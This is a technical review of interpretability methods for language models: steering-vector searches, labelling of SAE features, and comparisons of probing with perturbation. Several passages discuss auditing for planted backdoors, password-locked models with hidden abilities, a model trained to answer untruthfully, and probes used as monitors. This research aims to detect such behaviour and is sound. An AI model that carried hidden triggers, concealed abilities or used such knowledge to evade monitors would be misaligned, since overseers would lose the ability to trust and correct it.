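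The prompt strongly affects what the search can find. According to *Power Steering*, the method works best on prompts where two very different responses are both plausible, or where the model has an ability it isn't using. On requests for code or stories, most vectors only changed the style or format. An auditor therefore has to guess roughly what kind of prompt might bring out a hidden behaviour, even without knowing what the behaviour is.

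Researchers have mostly chosen layers by rule of thumb. Mack and Turner suggest perturbing layer 8 and measuring the effect eight layers before the end. The ARENA students used layers a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model. Mapping every pair of layers removes this choice but leaves far more vectors to examine.

Choosing the length is partly automated. For deep causal transcoding, Mack increases the length $R$ until the effects of random pushes differ from the Jacobian's predictions by a set amount. The same amount worked for several models, but in one case the resulting $R$ was too small and he had to quadruple it by hand. The ARENA students tried many values of $R$ and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether the answers were comprehensible. The share of comprehensible answers began to fall at about 0.55, and above 0.9 most were nonsense. They preferred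 about 0.7, where a score they call diversity was highest. But they define this score as the average similarity between answers, which should be highest when the vectors do nothing, so it isn't clear what the peak means.

*Power Steering* first used perturbations of length 10 at every layer, although the typical size of the MLP outputs varied about fiftyfold between layers. Perturbing the early layers produced incoherent text, while the late layers seemed unresponsive. Setting the length to 0.35 times the norm of the residual stream largely fixed both problems.

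Deciding which vectors are interesting takes the most work. Twelve vectors for each of 378 pairs of layers make 4,536 candidates for a single prompt. *Power Steering* generates text only for pairs where some vector causes a KL divergence above 0.5, but this filter is unreliable because some vectors with a high divergence only changed the formatting, or produced one strange word followed by the usual answer. The search also tested each vector in only one of its two directions, so it may have missed effects in the other.

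A program can select the vector when the right answers are known. Mack chose the vector for the password-locked model by its accuracy on 32 questions with known answers, so this step needed labels. Unexpected behaviour has no such score, so someone has to read the steered model's text. Generating that text is also slow. With the faster training procedure, Mack found that it took longer than learning the vectors.

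## From an influential direction to an explanation

An optimiser can find a direction that changes a model's output without showing what the direction means. Explaining the direction requires describing the change well enough to predict the results of new experiments. For example, "this direction makes the model write code" predicts that the model will write code on new prompts and rules out an answer in French prose. A fuller explanation would include how the later layers produce the change and whether the model uses the direction for the same purpose on ordinary text.

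### An explanation that passed a test

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that make language models better at mathematics. Each run trained one vector at one layer and left the model's weights unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from training the whole model.

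No layers come after this vector, so it can only shift the scores of the output tokens. It best matched the token "To" (cosine similarity 0.37), and it raised the probability of "To" mostly at the first word of the answer. Perhaps the vector helps by making the model open with "To". The team tested this by removing the vector and adding "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

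This is good evidence because the researchers got most of the effect with a completely different method. The last quarter of the gain must come from something else, which is still unexplained. A program can easily rank the tokens, but here people came up with the hypothesis and the test.

The team also traced how a vector added one layer earlier works. When they added it after the last block's attention layer instead of before, it kept over half of its gain, and a new vector trained at that point matched the original. The vector therefore hardly depends on the attention layer, and acts through the MLP and directly on the output scores.

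### Having a language model name the change

Most directions don't match a single word, so someone has to read the steered text and describe what changed. A language model can do much of this work:

1. Run the model on varied prompts with and without the perturbation, at several lengths and with both signs, and save the outputs.
2. Show a second language model some of the pairs and ask it to describe the difference.
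3. Generate new pairs from prompts that played no part in step 2. Give another language model the description and see how often it can tell which output came from the perturbed run.
4. Repeat everything with control directions, because a language model will usually find something to say about any two texts.

Automated labelling of SAE features usually starts from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. A language model reads these texts and guesses what they have in common. The resulting label describes when the feature is active, which can differ from how it affects the model's output. For example, a feature that is active after an opening bracket might make the model produce a closing one.

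*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reviews earlier evidence of this mismatch. Huang and colleagues found little causal effect even for high-scoring explanations of neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) described features by their effect on the output, and showed that descriptions based on activating texts do not capture this effect. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely score well on both their activating texts and their effect on the output. Directions from a search such as MELBO may not have any activating texts, so describing the output is the obvious way to label them.

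### Testing a label at more than one strength

Researchers often check a label by steering with one feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this covers one cell of a larger grid. The columns are different strengths, and the rows are a single feature, several features at once, and random directions that distort the activation equally.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was active in texts like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model was asked questions about its own nature, 96 times at each strength. For scale, the average activation at this layer had a norm of 1,577.

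| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the label described the feature's effect, a positive push should not remove the disclaimers. At +500, the model instead began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength had a varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering, so much of the change could come from the model losing its ability to write coherently.

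A feature in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gives a clearer case. At a strength of −200, every answer was written as "we", up from 5.6%, which the label would not lead a reader to expect. Of these answers, 88.9% were free of repetition. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, so most answers had both a disclaimer and the collective voice.

It is unclear how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent example. They say this is because the model already produces degenerate text at the strengths where its style changes. The screen therefore doesn't show that such cases are rare.

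They also found a problem with automating the whole procedure. Standard checks for broken text look for very short answers and words repeated many times in a row. At some strengths, the outputs all passed these checks even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A language model asked to describe such outputs might give a sensible-sounding label to text that is mostly recycled phrases. Adding a measure of vocabulary caught the problem.

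### Hundreds of vectors that make a model write code

Even an accurate description of a direction's effect on the output may fit other directions too. Jacob and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from a MELBO vector that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. They trained new vectors at the same layer to reproduce its average effect on the activations eight layers later, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the previous ones in an activation space of only 2,048 dimensions. Most of the first 800 or so also made the model write code, including on prompts not used to train the vectors.

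This doesn't mean that the model has 800 features for code. The new vectors were longer than the original, which had a norm of 7, and some stopped working when shortened to 7. Averaging the first two gave a mixture of code and refusals, and averaging the first 20 gave an ordinary refusal.

The averages are informative because a linear network could not behave this way. Suppose the Jacobian $J$ fully described the effect of a push, and two vectors had the same effect, $Jv_1 = Jv_2$. Then

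$$J\,\frac{v_1 + v_2}{2} = \frac{Jv_1 + Jv_2}{2} = Jv_1$$

so their average would have that effect too. A plateau could explain why it doesn't. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 22% as long as each of them, which may be too short to leave the plateau. One could test this by stretching the average back to full length.

Sinii and colleagues tried to repeat the finding with their reasoning vectors and failed. At layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they trained further vectors perpendicular to the original, and accuracy fell with each additional one. The training methods may explain the difference. Jacob and Turner trained each new vector to reproduce a known internal state, while Sinii and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so each vector had to improve the model's reasoning without such a target.

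They did find another way that different vectors can produce similar results. When they steered at an early layer, the resulting change was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. But by the end of the network, steering at any layer except the last had shifted the activation in a similar direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

### Does the network ignore most directions?

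Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. If $J$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits and $Jv_0 = 0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves its first-order effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect. They conclude that a steering vector's effect on the output is not enough to show that its direction represents a concept.

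The argument requires a direction $v_0$ that has no effect on the logits, and there may not be one. A linear map to a smaller space must send some directions to zero, but $J$ maps a few thousand dimensions to tens of thousands of logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that its rank can equal the number of input dimensions, in which case no such direction exists. They argue that the effective rank, which counts only singular values above a threshold, is much lower. But the directions below the threshold still have a weak effect. If the singular value along $v_0$ is 0.1, a push of length 1 moves the logits by 0.1 and a push of length 100 moves them by about 10, so one can't add arbitrary multiples of $v_0$ without changing the logits.

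Some models do have an exact null direction. If every layer reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, adding the same number to all coordinates has no effect, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Llama and Qwen, the models in this study, use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so this doesn't apply to them.

The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt. For two vectors to be equivalent on every prompt, their difference must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. The proof uses the null space of a single $J$ as if it were the same for all prompts. If the null space is the first axis for one prompt and the second axis for another, no direction lies in both.

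Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the effective rank of the covariance of activations from 200 prompts, not the rank of the Jacobian. They found an effective rank of 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. The covariance shows the directions in which activations vary, which may differ from the directions the output depends on. And if each prompt contributed one activation, the rank couldn't have exceeded 199 even if activations varied in all 4,096 dimensions.

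In their main experiment, they added random perpendicular vectors $v_\perp$ to steering vectors $v$ for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting text for each trait. The scores hardly changed, with an average difference of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But $v + v_\perp$ still contains all of $v$, and random perturbations usually have little effect. The result therefore shows that steering tolerates some noise, but not that a different direction could have the same effect.

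The logits changed much more than the trait scores. The table shows L2 distances between logits for some of the traits, when the added vector is as long as the steering vector. The last two columns show the measured effect of replacing $v$ with a random vector and a prediction of that effect, explained below.

| Model and trait | Steering with $v$ | Adding $v_\perp$ to $v$ | Replacing $v$ with a random vector | Predicted for the replacement |
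|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 153.0 |

In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits about as far as steering did, so the network is clearly sensitive to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the perpendicular vector had less effect than the random replacement, but the random vector itself is no more disruptive than the perpendicular one. The replacement also removes $v$. If these two changes are perpendicular at the output, applying Pythagoras' theorem to the first two columns gives their combined distance, and this prediction fits well.

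The experiment does support the weaker conclusion that two vectors can get nearly the same score for formality while producing quite different outputs. This matters for automated labelling because, if the test in step 3 measures only the trait that the label names, it can't detect anything else the direction does.

### Labels that are right only on average

A label can also fail because the direction's effect depends on the prompt. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the 2023 model Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

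Braun could partly predict which vectors would be unreliable. A contrastive vector is the mean of a set of activation differences, and steering worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions. A typical difference was about twice as long as the mean in the sets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest sets, because the differences there largely cancelled. If all differences in a set have the same length, these ratios correspond to average cosine similarities with the mean of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. An automated pipeline could compute how well the differences align before generating any steered text.

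He also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, for example with or without written instructions. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but worked about equally well on average. On individual questions, their effects were only weakly correlated, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. Vectors with similar average effects may therefore work on different questions. Tests of a label should measure how often the predicted change occurs as well as its average size.

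### Effects that ordinary text may never produce

A perturbation can produce an activation that no text would produce. Suppose a later layer computes $a + b$, where $a$ varies with the input and $b$ is always zero in practice. Pushing $b$ changes the output exactly as pushing $a$ does, but only by activating a dormant pathway, a computation that the weights allow but that ordinary inputs don't trigger. A direction can therefore control the output when perturbed even if the model doesn't normally control its output this way.

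Jacob and Turner consider this a possible explanation for their code vectors, especially since the vectors had to be so long. They suggest letting the model write a lot of code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. *Power Steering* did a similar check and found that its arithmetic vector was much more prominent on arithmetic prompts than on others. A positive result doesn't show that the model needs the direction. Testing that would require removing the naturally occurring component and seeing whether the behaviour suffers.

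The objection also applies to another experiment on steering grids. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed Qwen3-1.7B against three features at once, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. When asked for a tomato soup recipe, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Pushing against just one feature at the same strength left the recipes intact. Across six prompts, a strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers. It found them in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions that changed the activation's length and angle by about the same amount, and in none of 360 answers with five other sets of three features.

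The controls show that this kind of damage depends on the directions, not just the size of the push. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go further and conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing grounded text. But they had selected these features for being more active in introspective answers than in recipes and other instructions, so the features were probably only weakly active in a recipe. The perturbation would then have pushed them far below zero, to values that text may never produce. Testing necessity would require reducing each feature only to zero.

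Finding a dormant pathway is sometimes the goal, because it can show what a model could do. The backdoors that Mack and Turner planted were also dormant on ordinary prompts, and an auditor would want to know about them. The objection applies only when a dormant pathway is used to explain what a model normally does.

### Auditing a concept chosen in advance

One can also choose a concept first and test how much the model's decisions depend on it, rather than finding a direction and then naming it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) does this for gender and race in simulated decisions about court cases, credit, university admissions and medicine.

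They first compute a vector $v$ for the concept from separate texts. For each test case, they then replace the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \big((h - \bar h_0)\cdot \hat v\big)\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ rescaled to length one and $\bar h_0$ is the mean activation on neutral texts. The subtraction removes whatever the case already contains of the concept, so every case starts from the same neutral point. The strength $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and they scale $v$ so that this range matches the strengths of the concept they measured in a set of texts. This makes the off-distribution objection less serious. The slope of a straight line through the outputs is the sensitivity score. For a concept that should not matter, such as gender in credit scoring, the model passes if the slope is close to zero. For one that should matter, the slope has to be large enough.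 The auditor sets the threshold.

Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with the usual method of changing the text. In credit scoring, changing the stated gender altered Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit by less than 1%, but steering gave a sensitivity score of 5%, with higher predicted risk for men. In admissions and medicine, both methods mostly found little bias, so steering doesn't indicate bias in every task.

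The court cases show how much the result depends on the method. The only evidence against each defendant was something he or she had said. The table gives bias scores for conviction in percentage points, and a positive number means more convictions for black defendants.

| Model | Changing the dialect | Stating the race | Steering, vector from dialects | Steering, vector from writing about identity |
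|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Stating the defendant's race made all four models less likely to convict black defendants, perhaps because their training made them careful when a prompt mentions race. Steering gave bias scores of the opposite sign in every case. Cyberey and colleagues regard steering as the more robust method because its two vectors agree in sign. But that agreement doesn't establish how large the bias is. For Saul-7B, one vector's score is four times the other's, probably because the vectors come from different layers with different scaling.

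Choosing the concept first doesn't guarantee an accurate label either, because the vector may represent more than that concept. One dataset used to build the dialect vector contains tweets in African American Language and their translations into White Mainstream English, so the vector could also represent informality. A model that convicts people for speaking informally would then appear sensitive to race. Cyberey and colleagues report that steering had little effect on other variables relevant to the decisions, which is reassuring only about the variables they checked.

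Fitting a straight line can also hide a strong effect. The disclaimer rates in Qwen3-1.7B rise from 3.1% to 87.5% and then fall to 0%, but a line fitted to them has a slope of only −4.5 percentage points per step of 500. An auditor who relied on the slope could conclude that the model is nearly insensitive to that direction. Plotting the output at every strength would reveal the mistake, and steering along random directions of the same length would show whether a score of 5% is unusual.

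## Perturbation compared with probing

A probe tests whether one can read a property from an activation, while a perturbation tests whether changing the activation changes the output. The two tests can give different results in either direction, because a model can hold information that it never uses and can respond to activation changes that never occur on its data.

### Four cases in a small example

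Suppose an activation has four coordinates, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and we want to know whether it represents that a noun is plural. Let $z$ be 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. The later layers compute a single output, the score for a plural verb, as $y = 3x_1 + 3x_3$.

| Coordinate | Value on real text | Can a probe read $z$ from it? | Change in $y$ from a push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $z$ | yes | 3 |
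| $x_2$ | $z$ | yes | 0 |
| $x_3$ | always 0 | no | 3 |
| $x_4$ | noise unrelated to $z$ | no | 0 |

The model uses $x_1$ but not its copy, $x_2$. A probe can't learn anything from $x_3$ because it never varies, but perturbing $x_3$ reveals this dormant pathway.

A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts "plural" if the result is positive. In this example, it can reach 100% accuracy using $x_1$, $x_2$ or any mixture of the two with positive weights. Training usually favours small weights, which here means equal weights on both. A unit push along the probe's direction then changes $y$ by 2.1. If the unused copy were ten times larger, with $x_2 = 10z$, the probe's weight on it would be ten times its weight on $x_1$. Accuracy would still be 100%, but a unit push would change $y$ by only 0.3.

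*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, separates three claims about a probe. Weak decodability means that the probe works on new data of the same kind as its training data. Strong decodability means that it still works, without retraining, when someone changes the inputs so that the property it predicts takes a different value. A probe that relies on an accidental correlation can pass the first test but fail the second. Steerability, the only claim that involves a perturbation, means that moving the activation until the probe reads a different value changes the model's output as a real change in the input would.

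### Controls for the probe itself

The earliest doubts about probes concerned whether they detect anything in the model at all. A powerful enough classifier can learn a task by itself, using the activation only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

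On the language model ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The choice of measure also affects which layer looks better. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

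*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard use a more realistic control. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it the first and last states of the grid but none in between. One probe learned to read the intermediate states from the model's activations. Another learned to read the states that would have occurred if the commands had meant something else. If the second task is no harder in itself, a better score on the first must come from what the model learned, and the results supported this.

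Researchers still use control labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a particular activation will succeed. Activations from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The probes outperform controls with labels shuffled within each position, so they detect something besides position.

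Controls like these can show that the model's activations encode a property, but they can't distinguish $x_1$ from $x_2$ in the example, because both encode the property perfectly.

### Removing what the probe reads

One can turn a probe into a perturbation test by deleting the information that it reads and running the rest of the model. For a probe with unit direction $\hat w$, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

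Deletion is a push along $\hat w$ exactly as long as the activation's existing component. In the example with the enlarged copy, it sets both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to zero, because they vary together on real text. The output $y$ then no longer depends on whether the noun is plural, even though a unit push along the same direction hardly changed $y$. Deletion is therefore a better test of whether the model uses a property than of whether the probe found the right direction.

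In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this idea to BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. Because a real model may encode a property along many directions, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

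The table gives percentages for the final layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
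| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The basic part of speech clearly matters, since deleting it lowered performance by 32 points, while the random deletion lowered it by only four. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything. The most striking result is that deleting phrase boundaries did no harm, even though a probe detects them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion.

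In this test, however, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to predict a word from context.

The repeated deletion also does unnecessary damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) that these two newer methods remove information more precisely. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the class averages, so it deletes a single direction for a property with two values. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. Information in a nonlinear form can survive any of these deletions,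 so a model that performs equally well afterward may still use the property.

### Readable in one place, effective in another

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of disagreement in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from activations at the image positions that contained objects, but patching those activations could change the model's answer. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same positions, but patching them had little effect. By then, the model had apparently moved the information it needed to the position where it produces the answer.

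Probing can also fail to identify the layer where intervening has the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe was perfectly accurate at layer 5 but worked throughout layers 0 to 15, while the effect of intervening peaked sharply at layer 5.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B. They decomposed the activations into SAE features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12% with those the model used. Removing features from the overlap changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's direction thus contained some of what the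 model uses, mixed with much that it doesn't, like the mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

When a perturbation has no effect, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the direction than these results may suggest. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth with perfect accuracy from a model that had learned to answer untruthfully in some trials. Small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 of those trials at any strength tested. But the largest push was 8.6% of the typical activation norm, which rotates an activation by at most about 5°, so the activation could easily have stayed on a plateau even if the model used the direction.

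### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most methods learned one direction per concept from 144 example texts written by a language model. For detection, the benchmark measures how well the activation's component along the direction separates texts with the concept from texts without it. For steering, it adds the direction to the activations while the model follows an unrelated instruction. Another language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so fluent text without the concept scores zero.

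| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe and the difference of means are equally good detectors, but steering with the probe is less than half as effective. It is also less effective than steering with the SAE directions, which are much poorer detectors.

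One likely reason is that a probe uses some coordinates only to cancel noise. Suppose that $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $z$ is the concept and $n$ is random noise. The best probe computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$, so its direction is (0.707, −0.707). The difference of means points along (1, 0), because only $x_1$ changes with the concept on average. If the later layers compute $x_1 + x_2$, a push along the difference of means changes their output, but a push along the probe's direction has no effect.

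A direction that detects a concept well can also steer well. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction by training for detection and steering together. It detects concepts about as well as the probe and steers more than five times as well, but it steers less well than asking for the concept in a prompt. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each method and concept, so a badly chosen strength probably doesn't explain the differences.

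The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that counted words without looking at the model's activations scored 0.914. Much of the other methods' success may therefore come from vocabulary, which is another reason their directions need not match anything that controls the model's writing.

### A nonlinear probe that can also steer

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a method called a recursive feature machine to get directions for both purposes. It starts with a nonlinear probe $f$ that compares a new activation with labelled ones. It then computes the probe's gradient at each of the $n$ training activations and averages the results into a matrix:

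$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

The top eigenvector of $M$ is the direction to which the probe is most sensitive. The method uses $M$ to redefine the distance between activations, so that differences along important directions count for more, and then retrains the probe. After a few rounds, the top eigenvectors become the concept's directions. The calculation resembles finding singular vectors of the Jacobian, but it measures the sensitivity of the probe, not of the language model.

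Beaglehole and colleagues combine the directions from all layers for detection. On one test of hallucinated answers, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for an ordinary logistic probe at the best single layer. On a more general hallucination test, the best version of their method reached 84.6% and the single-layer logistic probe 71.0%, but combining logistic probes from all layers reached 81.8%.

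The steering method adds each layer's top direction to the activations at that layer. This changed the model's output for concepts including Shakespearean English, programming languages and dishonesty, and combinations of directions also worked, so a direction learned for reading a concept can sometimes control the output. But the directions are added at every layer at once, so success doesn't show that any one of them is important by itself.

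### Predicting where steering will work

To predict which readable directions will be effective, Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes reading activations with the model's own output layer instead of a trained probe. He applies this method, called the logit lens, at each layer and counts how often the correct next word ranks first. He then subtracts the average activation for the other answers from the average for one answer, adds the difference at that layer, and measures how much more likely the chosen answer becomes.

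Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest readability at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. But a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. In one demonstration, steering towards Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, where the answer was not readable with the logit lens.

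Billa explains this by treating the rest of the model as roughly linear. Adding $d$ to an activation then adds the scores the output layer would compute from $d$ alone, so steering works if those scores favour the intended word. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the model, but in earlier layers it leaves out what later layers do to the vector, which the Jacobian lens includes. Both of Billa's measures depend on a single output word, which probably makes them agree more than they would for a property such as honesty.

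Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the output layer can't read at all and that steering doesn't affect. When the least readable concepts are excluded, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two of the models but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. The test is still useful for choosing a layer, because it adds only about 10% to the computation needed to run the model once. Trying every layer of a 32-layer model would take about 30 times as much computation.

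### Activations for reading, gradients for steering

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, September 2026) compared directions built from activations with directions built from gradients, on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For a gender direction, one method averages the difference between the activations for "she" and "he" in the same sentence. Another computes how the model's loss would change with the activation if the next word were "she" and if it were "he", and averages the difference between these two gradients.

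Directions from activations were the best detectors, while directions from gradients had the largest effects on the output. When the researchers used both kinds to perturb activations, the gradient directions changed the probability of the target word about twice as much. Every intervention had to leave the model's general prediction quality almost unchanged, so damage to the model doesn't explain the larger effects. But most of the gradient directions' advantage disappeared when the researchers used all layers together instead of selecting one.

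The result makes sense in the four-coordinate example. The difference in activations is proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0), the direction in which the data vary, while the gradient of $y$ is (3, 0, 3, 0), which shows what the output depends on. A unit push along the gradient changes $y$ by 4.2, twice as much as a unit push along the difference. But half of that effect comes from the dormant $x_3$, so a stronger intervention isn't necessarily closer to how the model normally works.

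The comparison also gives gradients a less obvious advantage. Two copies of a sentence have identical activations until "she" or "he" appears, so the activation method has to measure the difference after that word, while the intervention has to act before it. Gradients are available at the earlier position because the model already gives each word a probability there. Drechsel and Herbold tested whether position matters using SAE features. Selecting these at the earlier position raised their average effect from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods.

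### Reading activations in words

An ordinary probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This decoder was a copy of the model under study. They inserted activations from layer 15 of the original model at the start of the decoder, followed by a question such as "What is the assistant's persona?". The training set has 16,732 examples in which the original model was instructed to pursue a goal, play a character or use some information. In many of them, the decoder received no activations from the instructions, so it had to infer the instructions from their effect on later tokens.

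On six kinds of factual question, the decoder was on average 32 percentage points more accurate than linear probes, even though the probes had training data for each kind. Given the activations for a phrase about a country, it identified the currency correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a probe. It was less accurate than a probe on athletes' positions, at 65.2% compared with 75.9%.

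Hewitt and Liang's objection also applies to these scores. The decoder is a language model that can already name Italy's currency, so it only has to detect "Italy" in the activation. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the activation contained the currency. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may also hallucinate. They use it to compute how the original model's activations would have to change to make a different answer likely, but they then retrain the model's weights with this signal, which doesn't test a single activation. One could test an activation by deleting what the decoder appears to read from it and checking whether the original model's behaviour changes.

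### What each method needs and what it can miss

| | Linear probe | Question-answering decoder | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | labelled examples of each property | thousands of question-answer pairs and the training of a second model | prompts, directions and a measure of the effect |
| Cost of each new test | one multiplication by a vector | a run of the decoder | a run of the remaining layers for each direction and size |
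| Can find without being asked | nothing outside its labels | unexpected answers, if someone asks the right question | any behaviour that a tested push brings out |
| Misleading success | the information is there but unused, or the probe learned the task itself | the decoder guesses from its own knowledge | the push activates a dormant pathway |
| Misleading failure | the information has a form that the probe can't read | the question is unlike those in training | the push is too short, or another pathway compensates |

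Probes need few examples. Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. But someone must suspect a property before they can label examples of it. A probe therefore couldn't have found the planted backdoors that Mack and Turner found by searching without labels.

If the goal is only to detect something, a probe does not need to read information that the model uses. A monitor for harmful requests can rely on an unused copy of the information, as long as that copy stays accurate. The monitor can also run alongside the model without changing its answer. Perturbation is a poor substitute because it measures how the model responds to a change, not whether a particular text contains the property.

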